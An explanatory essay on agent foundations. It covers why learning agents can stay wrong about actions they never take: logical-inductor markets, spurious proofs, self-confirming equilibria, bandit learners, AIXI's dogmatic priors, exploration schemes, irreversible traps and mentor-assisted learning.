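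This leaves more room for error when v is high, but those errors do less harm. An agent that has settled on the 10 can believe anything about the 5 without losing utility. If it has settled on the 5, its estimate for the 10 can only lie between 0 and 0.5, but with any estimate in that range it loses half the available utility. Errors are harmful only when an action's true value is above v and its estimated value is below v.

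*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as a general pattern. An agent wrongly marks an action as bad and so doesn't take it, which may remove the feedback that would have corrected the mistake, depending on how the agent evaluates its options. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) points out that a hypothesis about what would follow from an action can be refuted, since the agent can take the action to test it. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest conditional expectation never runs this test on the 10, and would need a reason to explore before it did.

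### Whether the rich trader is an artificial case

William_S, a commenter on Garrabrant's post, asked whether the example of a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the underlying difficulty, or whether this way of choosing actions also fails in other ways. Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to use something like worst-case analysis, such as imagining a hostile trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

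The objection has some force. The pessimist is a strange trader because it is right about the 5 and completely wrong about the 10, and nobody building a logical inductor would deliberately put it first. The construction would be of little use if the aim were to predict what a typical logical inductor does.

In the simplified market, any group of traders that undervalues the 10 and has slightly more than half the money produces the same result as a single pessimist with 99%. They can have different reasons and disagree about how bad the 10 is, as long as their bets keep its conditional expectation below 0.5. If they have this majority when the agent first faces the problem, they keep it, because none of them loses money on the 10.

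The designer also has to choose the order of the traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that even the algorithm's running time depends heavily on this order. An order that looks neutral still gives some traders far more money than others, much as a prior gives some hypotheses more weight. This initial distribution of money hardly matters in the long run for most questions, because traders who are wrong lose money, but it can permanently decide the outcome for untaken actions.

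### When the agent can prove what an action would bring

Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that the problem might come from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. An agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop, can find out what is provable and doesn't need to be forced to try its options. Eisenstat answered with the repair mentioned earlier, a market that always follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and prices everything already proved at 1.

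Suppose the deductive process has proved "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" before the market sets the day's prices. The price of "the agent takes the 10 and its utility is below 1" must then be 0. All the probability of taking the 10 is therefore on the case where the utility is 1, so the expected utility conditional on taking the 10 is 1, however unlikely the agent is to take it.

The conditional expectation for the 5 is 0.5 by the same reasoning, up to rounding, so the agent takes the 10. The repair works even when a price is exactly 0. If the market is certain that the agent won't take the 5, the convention sets the conditional expectation for the 5 to 1, which ties with the 10, and the agent breaks ties by taking the 10. The pessimist can't use its money to prevent this, because the market no longer allows the prices it would need.

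However, the repair requires a proof for each action before the agent chooses, and Eisenstat was concerned with decisions in which the agent has no such proof. For instance, an agent might have to choose between two methods of searching for the answer to a hard problem. It cannot prove how well either will do without running it, so it has to judge by how similar searches went.

A generalisation can make a statement very probable without making it certain, and for an untaken action even a very high probability is not enough to fix the utility the market expects from that action. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.001 to the agent taking the 10, and 0.00001 to the agent taking it and getting a utility of 1. The sentence "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" is false only if the agent takes the 10 and gets less, which has a probability of 0.00099, so the sentence has a probability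 of about 99.9%. But the probability of a utility of 1 given that the agent takes the 10 is 0.00001 divided by 0.001, or 1%.

The sentence has a high price almost entirely because the market puts a low price on the agent taking the 10, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. A proof determines the conditional expectation by making the price of the exception, where the agent takes the 10 and the rest of the sentence is false, exactly 0. Inductive evidence only makes that price small, and the price of taking the 10 is small too, which leaves the conditional expectation undetermined. Eisenstat thought these decisions were a different kind of problem and would need new ideas.

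Proofs can also lead an agent to reject a good action. *Troll Bridge*, which sets out results by Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay off it for 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10. In one version, the agent gives probability 0 to everything its logic refutes. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses, a rule meant to stop it from ever being certain that it won't. Otherwise it crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0.

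Suppose the agent could prove that crossing brings −10. It would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it could cross only because of the rule about probability 0, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim. The agent can prove this conditional about crossing, so it proves that crossing brings −10 and stays off the bridge.

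The argument against crossing works just as well if the explosion loses the agent only 0.000001, and however confident the agent is that its logic is sound, so the agent isn't refusing out of caution about a small risk. *Troll Bridge* reports that an agent using a logical inductor and occasional exploration can cross for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. The proof overrides a long record of successful crossings, whereas in the five-and-ten problem a proof protects the agent from a false price.

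An agent can avoid the argument's conclusion by following its proofs less strictly. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* finds this remedy worryingly unprincipled. Following logic more closely makes an agent's beliefs harder to exploit, and no accepted principle of good belief gives the agent a reason to make an exception in this case.

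## The same failure in games, repeated trials and proof-based agents

An agent can get stuck in this way without a market. In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher describes a robot that does not cross the street even when no cars are coming. It has never crossed, so it does not know whether a car would hit it and has no reason to start crossing. Similar failures occur in game theory, the economics of learning and two mathematical models of ideal agents. None of these cases involves conditional contracts, so refunded bets cannot be the whole explanation.

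### Players who are wrong about moves nobody makes

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's strategy is the best reply to what that player expects of the others, and those expectations are correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) weakens the second requirement, so that players' beliefs about each other have to be correct only at the points in the game that play reaches. Players who repeat a self-confirming equilibrium never see anything that contradicts their beliefs, even if they are wrong about how others would respond to a move nobody makes.

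In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine describe a policy maker who chooses high or low inflation and a public that responds with high or low unemployment. The policy maker gets 2 units if unemployment is low, plus 1 if inflation is low. The public would choose low unemployment under either policy, but the policy maker wrongly believes that low inflation would lead to high unemployment.

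| Policy | What the policy maker expects | What it would bring |
|---|---|---|
| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

The policy maker chooses high inflation, expects a payoff of 2 and gets it. (Fudenberg and Levine put this payoff at 1, but the payoffs they list add up to 2.) As in the five-and-ten problem, the policy maker correctly estimates the payoff of the chosen option but underestimates that of the better one.

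The same outcome can occur in a Nash equilibrium if the public would in fact respond to low inflation with high unemployment. The policy maker's belief would then be true, but the response would hurt the public for no reason. The public can plan this response only because it never has to carry it out.

Reinhard Selten's 1975 refinement of Nash equilibrium, trembling-hand perfection, rules this out by supposing that players sometimes slip, making each unintended move with some small probability, say 1%. The public then sometimes faces low inflation, so a bad response to it would lower its expected payoff, and the public's best plan is low unemployment. In an equilibrium, the policy maker's beliefs are correct in every situation that can occur, and slips make every situation possible. The policy maker therefore expects a payoff of nearly 3 from low inflation and chooses it. An equilibrium of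 the original game passes Selten's test only if it is the limit of equilibria with slips as the probability of slipping goes to zero, and the high-inflation equilibrium is not.

These slips are hypothetical. They remove the false belief because an equilibrium assumes correct beliefs at every point play can reach, so no player has to learn from a slip. A real learner benefits only if it actually slips, and does so often enough to learn what happens next.

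Fudenberg and Levine report that sufficiently patient players try enough unusual moves to correct false beliefs about play one step away from the usual path. False beliefs about play two or more steps away can survive no matter how patient the players are, because experimenting is worth little at a point the game rarely reaches.

Players can also correct some beliefs by reasoning. In 1999 Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a refinement in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict responses they have never seen. A policy maker who knows that the public prefers low unemployment can work out what would follow low inflation. This is similar to Eisenstat's repair for the market, where a proof about an action determines its price. Both work only for someone who already knows the relevant facts.

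A little evidence about the untaken option can be misleading. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that grant monopolies to a foreign investor, who invests one unit in each. Each unit brings a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves both units to the other. Refusing therefore appears to bring a benefit of 0, and granting a little over 3. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest and each unit would bring 4, but experiments in one country at a time would never reveal this.

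Laboratory experiments suggest that people lose a lot of money through untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Second players knowingly lose money when they reject low offers, while first players lose money without knowing it when a different offer would have earned them more. In the experiments that Fudenberg and Levine analysed, the unknowing losses were three to five times larger than the knowing ones. But subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so the results are evidence of slow learning, not of beliefs that would last forever.

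### An optimal learner that settles on the worse option

The policy maker never experiments, but the seller in Rothschild's (1974) *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* does. The seller can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely a customer is to buy at either. This is called a "two-armed bandit" problem, after a slot machine with two arms that pay out at unknown rates. The seller maximises the total discounted value of future profits, and so takes into account that today's sale or refusal will help with later decisions. Even this seller may settle permanently on the less profitable price. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, state the general result that when arms provide no information about each other, a learner that discounts future rewards always has some chance of settling on a worse arm.

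Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper includes an example of this failure that is easy to calculate. An old option always pays 0, and a new one pays +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The learner starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen two successes and three failures, and it discounts rewards by 10% per round. Its best strategy is to try the new option until failures outnumber successes by two, counting the five imagined outcomes, and then switch permanently to the old option.

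Suppose the new option succeeds 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.2 per round on average. A learner who knew this would always use it. But our learner starts one failure away from quitting, so it has a 40% chance of quitting after a single try. The chance that it succeeds once, then fails twice and quits is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6%. Adding up all the sequences that make it quit gives a total probability of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. In Fudenberg and Levine's simulations, the learner earned about 51% of what it could have earned if it had known the truth from the start.

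The learner quits even though it takes the value of information into account. At the start it expects to lose 0.2 by trying the new option, and it tries it anyway to learn more. In 1979 John Gittins published an index that measures such an option's worth, including what the learner may gain from that information. *Gittens Index* (2019), an entry in an online statistics glossary, lists some of its values for a learner that values each round's reward at 75% of the previous round's, where a success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. An option with one success and one failure has an average of 0.5 but an index of 0.6211, so it is worth trying even if a safe alternative yields 0.6. After one more failure the index is 0.4256, and a learner with a safe alternative that yields 0.5 stops trying the option. The safe alternative provides no information about the abandoned one, so the index stays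 at 0.4256 forever.

Patience reduces this risk. With the same starting beliefs, a learner that values each round half as much as the previous one never tries the new option. As the learner becomes more patient, its earnings approach what it could have earned if it had known the truth.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem makes no such calculation. It compares expectations for the current day's utility and gives no weight to what it might learn for later days. Suppose it did, and that it read the market's estimate of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the 10 always brings 1 and a 99% chance that it always brings 0. Taking the 10 once would settle the question, at an average cost of 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49. If the result was good, the agent would gain 0.5 on every later day. If it values each day at a fraction d of the day before, the expected gain is

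0.01 × 0.5 × d/(1 − d)

This is greater than 0.49 only if d is above 98/99. An agent that values tomorrow at 99% of today would take the 10, but one that values it at 98% would not. So weighing information can lead a patient agent to experiment, but for any fixed d below 1, a richer pessimist could push the estimate low enough to prevent the experiment.

A learner can also get stuck even when it gets feedback every day. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so neither a sale nor a refusal favours either formula. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two thirds and maximises expected revenue from the next customer only will charge exactly 1, so the seller's beliefs never change. Revenue averages 0.5 per customer,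 whereas the best price would earn about 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

Harrison and colleagues show that two modified versions of this short-sighted strategy avoid the problem. With either version, the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit no matter how many customers arrive.

### A Bayesian agent that never disobeys its prior

Rothschild's seller avoids a better option because of bad luck with its first few customers, but an agent can also do so because of the beliefs it starts with. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI gives a positive prior weight to every environment in a very large class that includes all the computable ones, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Because it plans ahead for everything it might observe,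 it values information correctly given its own beliefs.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose, for example "always take the 5". They begin with an ordinary prior mixture of environments and add one punishing environment. The punishing environment behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture predicts as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The dogmatic prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε.

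Let ε be 0.1, so the odds in favour of the punishing environment are 10 to 1. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 10 to 1 however long it does so. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. Departing from the policy brings 0 with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, so its expected value is at most 0.091. The agent therefore follows the policy if it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. An agent that gets 0.5 every day by taking the 5 would have no reason to try the 10.

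The punishing environment resembles the pessimist in the market. It is wrong only about what the agent never does, so it never loses weight to a better hypothesis. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay on how such agents should experiment, makes the same comparison. But each of AIXI's hypotheses takes the agent's actions as inputs and gives probabilities for what follows. AIXI's estimate for an untaken action is therefore well defined without dividing one tiny probability by another, even if AIXI is sure not to take the action. The problem of dividing by a vanishing price is specific to the market, and an agent that doesn't have this problem can still be wrong forever about an untaken action.

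Valuing information does not help AIXI either. Under the hypothesis it considers most likely, a single experiment would eliminate all its future reward, so it could never use what it learned. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, taking the 10 has no effect on later days.

When an agent only predicts, a bad prior does much less harm. AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, which makes only a limited number of errors on a computable sequence with no randomness, even with a bad prior. The method sees the next item whatever it predicted, so it can learn from every error. But if AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, it gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by guessing at random.

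AIXI does learn to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but Leike and Hutter point out that this result does not cover actions it never takes. They also describe an exception, a class of problems in which a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally. In these problems, the agent can always recover from its mistakes and looks further ahead as time passes.

One objection is that no sensible designer would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. The dogmatic prior is also not especially complicated, since a program for it needs little more than programs for the ordinary prior and the policy. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the prior mixture, by pairing every environment with a punishing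 version that has a much higher weight.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that unfounded fears of this kind will rarely matter in practice. A world in which a harmless-looking action brings permanent disaster needs an extra law of nature, and priors that favour simple hypotheses make such worlds less probable. The agent could also rule out most of them with evidence from elsewhere, as engineers can learn about a large explosion by testing small ones. A commenter on the essay replied that some simple hypotheses predict well up to a critical moment and then fail, so no earlier evidence would expose them. I give the essay's argument some weight for worlds with regular laws, but it amounts to an assumption about the prior, and Bayes' rule does not supply that assumption.

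Later work on Bayesian agents treats the problem as well established. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, cites the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never come to act optimally. It says that added exploration can reduce the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were the real one.

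### An agent that proves "if I take the 10, I get 0"

Logic alone can also make an agent take the 5, before it has any experience. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that knows its own program and its environment's. For each action, the agent searches Peano arithmetic for a proof that "if the agent takes this action, its utility is u", and keeps the first value of u it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest value. In this version the utilities are 5 and 10.

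Suppose the agent takes the 5. Then "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true simply because its condition is false, and so is "if the agent takes the 10, it gets a million". An agent that finds the first of these sentences before the correct one can end up taking the 5. The argument uses Löb's theorem, like the argument against crossing the troll's bridge:

1. The agent finds a proof of "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5", which follows from the rules of the problem.
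2. Suppose that arithmetic proves "the agent takes the 5". It then also proves "the agent does not take the 10".
3. From this it proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", because the condition is false.
4. If the agent finds this proof before the correct one, it compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
5. So if "the agent takes the 5" is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it proves "the agent takes the 5".
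6. The supposition in step 2 is therefore correct, and the agent takes the 5.

Every proof in this argument is valid. Researchers call the sentence about the 10 a spurious counterfactual, because it is true but has nothing to do with what the agent would get by taking the 10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. It describes an agent that checks proofs supplied by a separate program. If that program is malicious, it can mislead the agent with a valid proof.

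The argument works only for an agent that finds the spurious proof first (step 4), and only if arithmetic can prove that it will (step 5). Without these restrictions, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, which is a contradiction.

Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when the argument succeeds for an agent that has a halting oracle and tests possible utilities in a known order. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the 5 if the first utility it tests for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tests for the 5. For example, it takes the 5 if it first tests 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, but takes the 10 if it first tests 20 for the 10.

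The only order that guarantees the best action in every such problem starts with the highest possible utility for each action. With that order, a proof that the agent will not take the 10 would make taking the 10 appear to have the highest possible utility. The agent would then take it, so arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists.

Vladimir Nesov had already suggested a more direct way to achieve this, the "chicken rule". Before considering any utilities, the agent checks whether arithmetic proves that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. So if arithmetic is sound, there is no proof that the agent will avoid the 10, and step 3 lacks its premise. The agent finds the correct sentences about both actions and takes the 10.

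Benson-Tilsen is not entirely satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only raise the probability to something infinitely small. That is not enough for the five-taking agent, because the pessimist keeps the price of taking the 10 slightly above 0, so a rule that applies only at 0 would never be triggered.

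The proof-based agent and the five-taking agent both undervalue the 10, but they make different kinds of error. "If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is a theorem about the proof-based agent. It is true because the agent does not take the 10, and no observation could refute it unless arithmetic were unsound. The agent's mistake is to use this theorem to judge what taking the 10 would bring. The market's conditional expectation of 0.01, by contrast, does not follow from anything the market has proved. The market could have put it at 0.4 and passed the same test, and the traders behind the low estimate would lose their money if the agent took the 10 even once.

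Drescher's robot could stay on the pavement for either reason. If it has proved that it will not cross, and has concluded that a car will hit it if it does, the chicken rule can remove the proof without the robot ever stepping into the road. If it has no evidence about crossing, there is no proof to remove, and the robot must either learn what cars do from some other source or cross.

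## Forcing the agent to try every action

The most direct way to teach Drescher's robot about traffic is to make it cross the street now and then, whatever it expects to happen. Garrabrant considers this repair for the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Choose a small number ε, say 1%, and put two new lines ahead of the old rule:

Aₙ = 5 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε

Aₙ = 10 if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε

Otherwise, Aₙ is the action with the higher conditional expectation, or 10 if they are tied

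The agent now takes any action to which the market assigns a probability near zero. This resembles the chicken rule, but the chicken rule never triggers if arithmetic is sound, whereas this agent takes such actions repeatedly.

### How the pessimist goes broke

Suppose the pessimist is rich, so the agent prefers the 5. If a share in "the agent takes the 10" costs less than 1 cent, the agent takes the 10 and the buyer gains more than 99 cents. If the share costs more than 1 cent, the agent takes the 5 and the seller keeps the money. Traders therefore push the price so close to 1 cent that no trader can predict which side it will fall on, and the agent takes the 10 on about one day in a hundred.

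In *What Would I Do?*, the 2020 talk that introduced the game of going left or right, Garrabrant presents this as a way for a program to produce randomness without a coin. The program predicts its own output and does the opposite. It behaves like a fair coin if the threshold is one half, and like a coin that lands heads 1% of the time if the threshold is 1%.

The pessimist can see the price but can't use it to stay out of the market on the days when the agent explores. Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so a trader that bets heavily when the share costs 1.0001 cents must bet almost as heavily when it costs 0.9999 cents.

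Contracts on the 10 now settle infinitely often. The pessimist in the earlier accounts, with $99 against its rival's $1, loses everything the first time the agent explores. A more cautious pessimist stakes only slightly more than its rival, enough to keep the conditional expectation just below 0.5. It then loses about $1 at the first exploration, $2 at the second and $4 at the third, because the rival's money doubles each time. After six explorations the rival has about $64 and the pessimist about $36, too little to keep the expectation below 0.5. At one exploration every hundred days, six explorations take about 600 days.

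The rule also keeps the price of the 10 near 1 cent, so the conditional price is no longer a ratio of two prices that both approach zero.

Once the pessimist is broke, the conditional expectation for the 10 rises towards 1 and the agent prefers the 10. The rule now makes it take the 5 on about 1% of days. Its average utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, compared with 0.5 under the pessimist.

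Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of days on which the agent takes the 5 is at most ε. This means that the fraction of days so far on which it has taken the 5 keeps returning to ε or below, or arbitrarily close to it, but need not stay there. If the results of its choices arrive slowly, a self-predicting program can produce the same output many times in a row and still be unpredictable to every efficient trader.

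With more than two actions, the designer can use a separate sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below ε. The agent explores on days when this sentence is true, taking whichever action it least expects to take while exploring. With k actions, it takes each one on at least a fraction ε/k of days in the long run. If utility depends only on the action, and no two actions have the same utility, the agent eventually takes the best action whenever it isn't exploring.

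The talk also describes an agent that never compares expected utilities. It asks which direction it probably took, given that it won, and copies those probabilities. In the game, left always wins and right wins half the time, so if the agent goes left with probability p, its probability of having gone left given a win is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

A probability of 10% rises to 18%, then 31%, and continues towards 1. But a probability of 0 stays at 0, so this agent also needs the exploration rule to be sure of discovering that left is better. When a listener objected to adding such a rule just to get accurate beliefs, Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful", though he knew of nothing better.

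### How little exploration is enough

An agent that always explores 1% of the time never gets closer to acting optimally. It would do better to explore less and less, as long as it still explores often enough to bankrupt the pessimist. Suppose for now that it decides whether to explore each day by an independent random draw.

If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day n, the expected total number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. From day 11 onward, the expected number is only about 0.001, so a pessimist that starts betting then will almost certainly never lose money on its false belief.

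Exploring with probability 1/n on day n looks better, because the probability goes to zero but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. On average, the agent explores about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 days and about 14 times in the first million. This would be enough if the agent faced the same problem every day and the pessimist bet every day.

But suppose the most important decisions come on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the pessimist bets against the 10 only on those days. The agent explores on those days with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected number of explorations that could hurt the pessimist is again 1. The agent may learn to take the 10 on all other days and still take the 5 when the choice matters most. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the same weakness in ordinary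 learning algorithms. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that is visible only once every 2ᵗ steps.

If the exploration probability declines more slowly, the same problem occurs on a sparser set of days. An agent that explores with probability 1/log₂ n explores infinitely often on the powers of 2, but on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum. For any simple rate that goes to zero, some set of days is sparse enough to make the sum of the exploration probabilities finite.

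In Garrabrant's solution, every efficiently computable set of days adds to the probability of exploring on the days it contains. A set is efficiently computable if a fast program can decide which days belong to it. Each such set X has a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. If day n is the kth day in X, then X contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring on day n. The total probability is the sum of these contributions over all the sets that contain day n.

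For example, let the set of all days have weight 1/2 and the set {2, 4, 8, …} have weight 1/4. On day 1,023, the first set contributes 1/2 × 1/1,023, or about 0.05%. On day 1,024, which is the tenth day in the second set, that set adds 1/4 × 1/10 = 2.5%. Other sets add more on both days.

On the days in any set X, the expected number of explorations is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The probability of exploring on a given day still goes to zero. This is because a finite number of sets hold all but a tiny part of the total weight, their contributions each shrink towards zero, and the remaining sets together can never contribute more than their weight. The fraction of days on which the agent explores therefore goes to zero too, which is why Garrabrant calls this density-zero exploration. The scheme does not cover sets of days that no fast program can pick out, but efficiently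 computable traders cannot pick them out either.

This guarantee can take an extremely long time to matter. In the example, the expected number of explorations on days in the set {2, 4, 8, …} reaches one by the 31st member, day 2,147,483,648. Reaching ten takes about 10¹⁷ members. The pessimist eventually goes broke, but the agent may take the worse option on many important days first.

### Traders that keep the agent from exploring

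An agent that decides when to explore by predicting its own actions is harder to protect from traders than one that explores at random. A random draw triggers exploration with probability 1/n regardless of market prices. Under the threshold rule, the agent explores only if the price falls below the threshold, and traders can spend money to keep it above.

Garrabrant gives an example with three traders, set in the game where left always wins. Let the threshold on day n be 1/n, and let the traders act only on a sparse set of days, such as the powers of 2:

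1. The first trader, which has almost all the money, holds the probability of winning given that the agent goes left at about 0.
2. The second buys shares in "the agent goes left" to keep their price just above 1/n.
3. The third keeps the probability of winning given that the agent goes right slightly above 0.

The price of going left never falls below the threshold, so the agent doesn't explore on these days. It compares roughly 0 for left with a little more than 0 for right, and goes right. The first trader's contracts are void. The second trader buys shares that prove worthless, but one share on each of these days costs 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total. The third trader's losses are also limited, because the price it maintains is close to 0. All three traders can continue forever, and the agent never goes left on these days.

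If the threshold were fixed at 1%, the second trader would lose a cent per share every time and eventually run out of money. If the threshold is simple and goes to zero, the traders can choose days on which the thresholds have a finite sum.

Setting the thresholds by Garrabrant's density-zero scheme removes this opportunity. To stop the agent from exploring on the days in a set X, traders have to keep the price of "the agent explores" at p(X)/k or more on the kth of these days. These prices add up to infinity, so if the agent explored only finitely often, another trader could exploit the market by selling them one share each time. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the agent must explore infinitely often on X.

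The argument works only if the seller soon learns whether the agent explored. Otherwise, its unsettled sales could accumulate without limit, and in some plausible world it would owe a dollar on every one. Its possible losses would then be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. It could wait for the result of each sale before making the next, but if the waiting time keeps doubling, it sells only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th days of X and so on. Its total income is then limited to about p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2p(X). For most theorems about logical inductors, a trader can wait as long as it likes for results because the mistake it profits from does not shrink in the meantime, but here the price of exploration keeps falling while the trader waits.

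The researcher who raised this difficulty later withdrew it as a serious objection. Suppose an efficiently computable schedule picks days in X so that each result arrives before the next scheduled day. These days form a set B, with its own weight and contributions p(B), p(B)/2, p(B)/3 and so on. A trader that sells only on the days in B never waits on more than one result at a time, and its income is unlimited if the agent stops exploring. The agent therefore explores infinitely often on B, and so also on X. The original calculation was correct but left out the exploration that the scheme assigns to B. The guarantee still depends on such a schedule existing.

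### Actions that cannot be undone

These schemes assume that a bad action costs the agent only one day's utility. Suppose there is a third action, a trap, that reduces its utility to 0 forever. If it takes the trap by a random draw on 1% of days, its chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days is about 0.004%. If it takes the trap with probability 1/n from day 2 onwards, its chance of avoiding it through day N is

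1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

which goes to zero more slowly. With a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent has about a 29% chance of never taking the trap at all, but that is also its chance of never exploring a good action in the same way. For independent draws, an infinite sum of probabilities makes infinitely many trials certain, and a finite sum means that the trials eventually stop. The agent cannot have the first for the 10 and the second for the trap unless it already knows which is which.

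*Musings on Exploration* describes actions that no agent should try just to see what happens, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when already near the ground. The essay points out that the usual setting for these agents hides the problem because it scores each day's utility separately. It predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own program would remove the exploration rule. A commenter doubted this, since an agent could recognise that it needs the rule to reason about its alternatives.

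Another commenter suggested that an agent using a logical inductor could learn mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. Each agent would then have only a small chance of taking a disastrous action while exploring. The essay's author replied that the standard rule requires infinitely many explorations over all time, and that learning from other agents would not reduce that number.

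Cohen and colleagues prove that the conflict goes well beyond the threshold rule. They consider "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward gets arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in a trap meets it easily, since no policy would do better there.

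Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer reach any destructive outcome would have lost much of its power to act.

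The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has tried some plan n times and then stops. There is a computable environment that would have produced the same experience so far, but in which the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent must approach optimal behaviour in that environment too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k separate attempts is at most 0.99ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

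A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that approach optimal behaviour only on average, including one that uses Thompson sampling, a suggested remedy for AIXI's dogmatic prior. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may stop exploring when it judges the risk too high, which seems reasonable given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never be certain that he wasn't missing out.

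Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No learning rule can guarantee the right choice, so the agent needs another source of information. In their model, it can ask a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. Cohen and colleagues had earlier proposed an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

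A mentor would help the agent in the five-and-ten problem if the mentor told it to take the 10, because the agent would then take it and the contracts on that action would settle. If the mentor shares the agent's false belief, those contracts remain void. Plaut and colleagues guarantee performance close to the mentor's, which may be far from the best possible. They report a stronger result by Kosoy (2019), who proved that in environments with finitely many states, the agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

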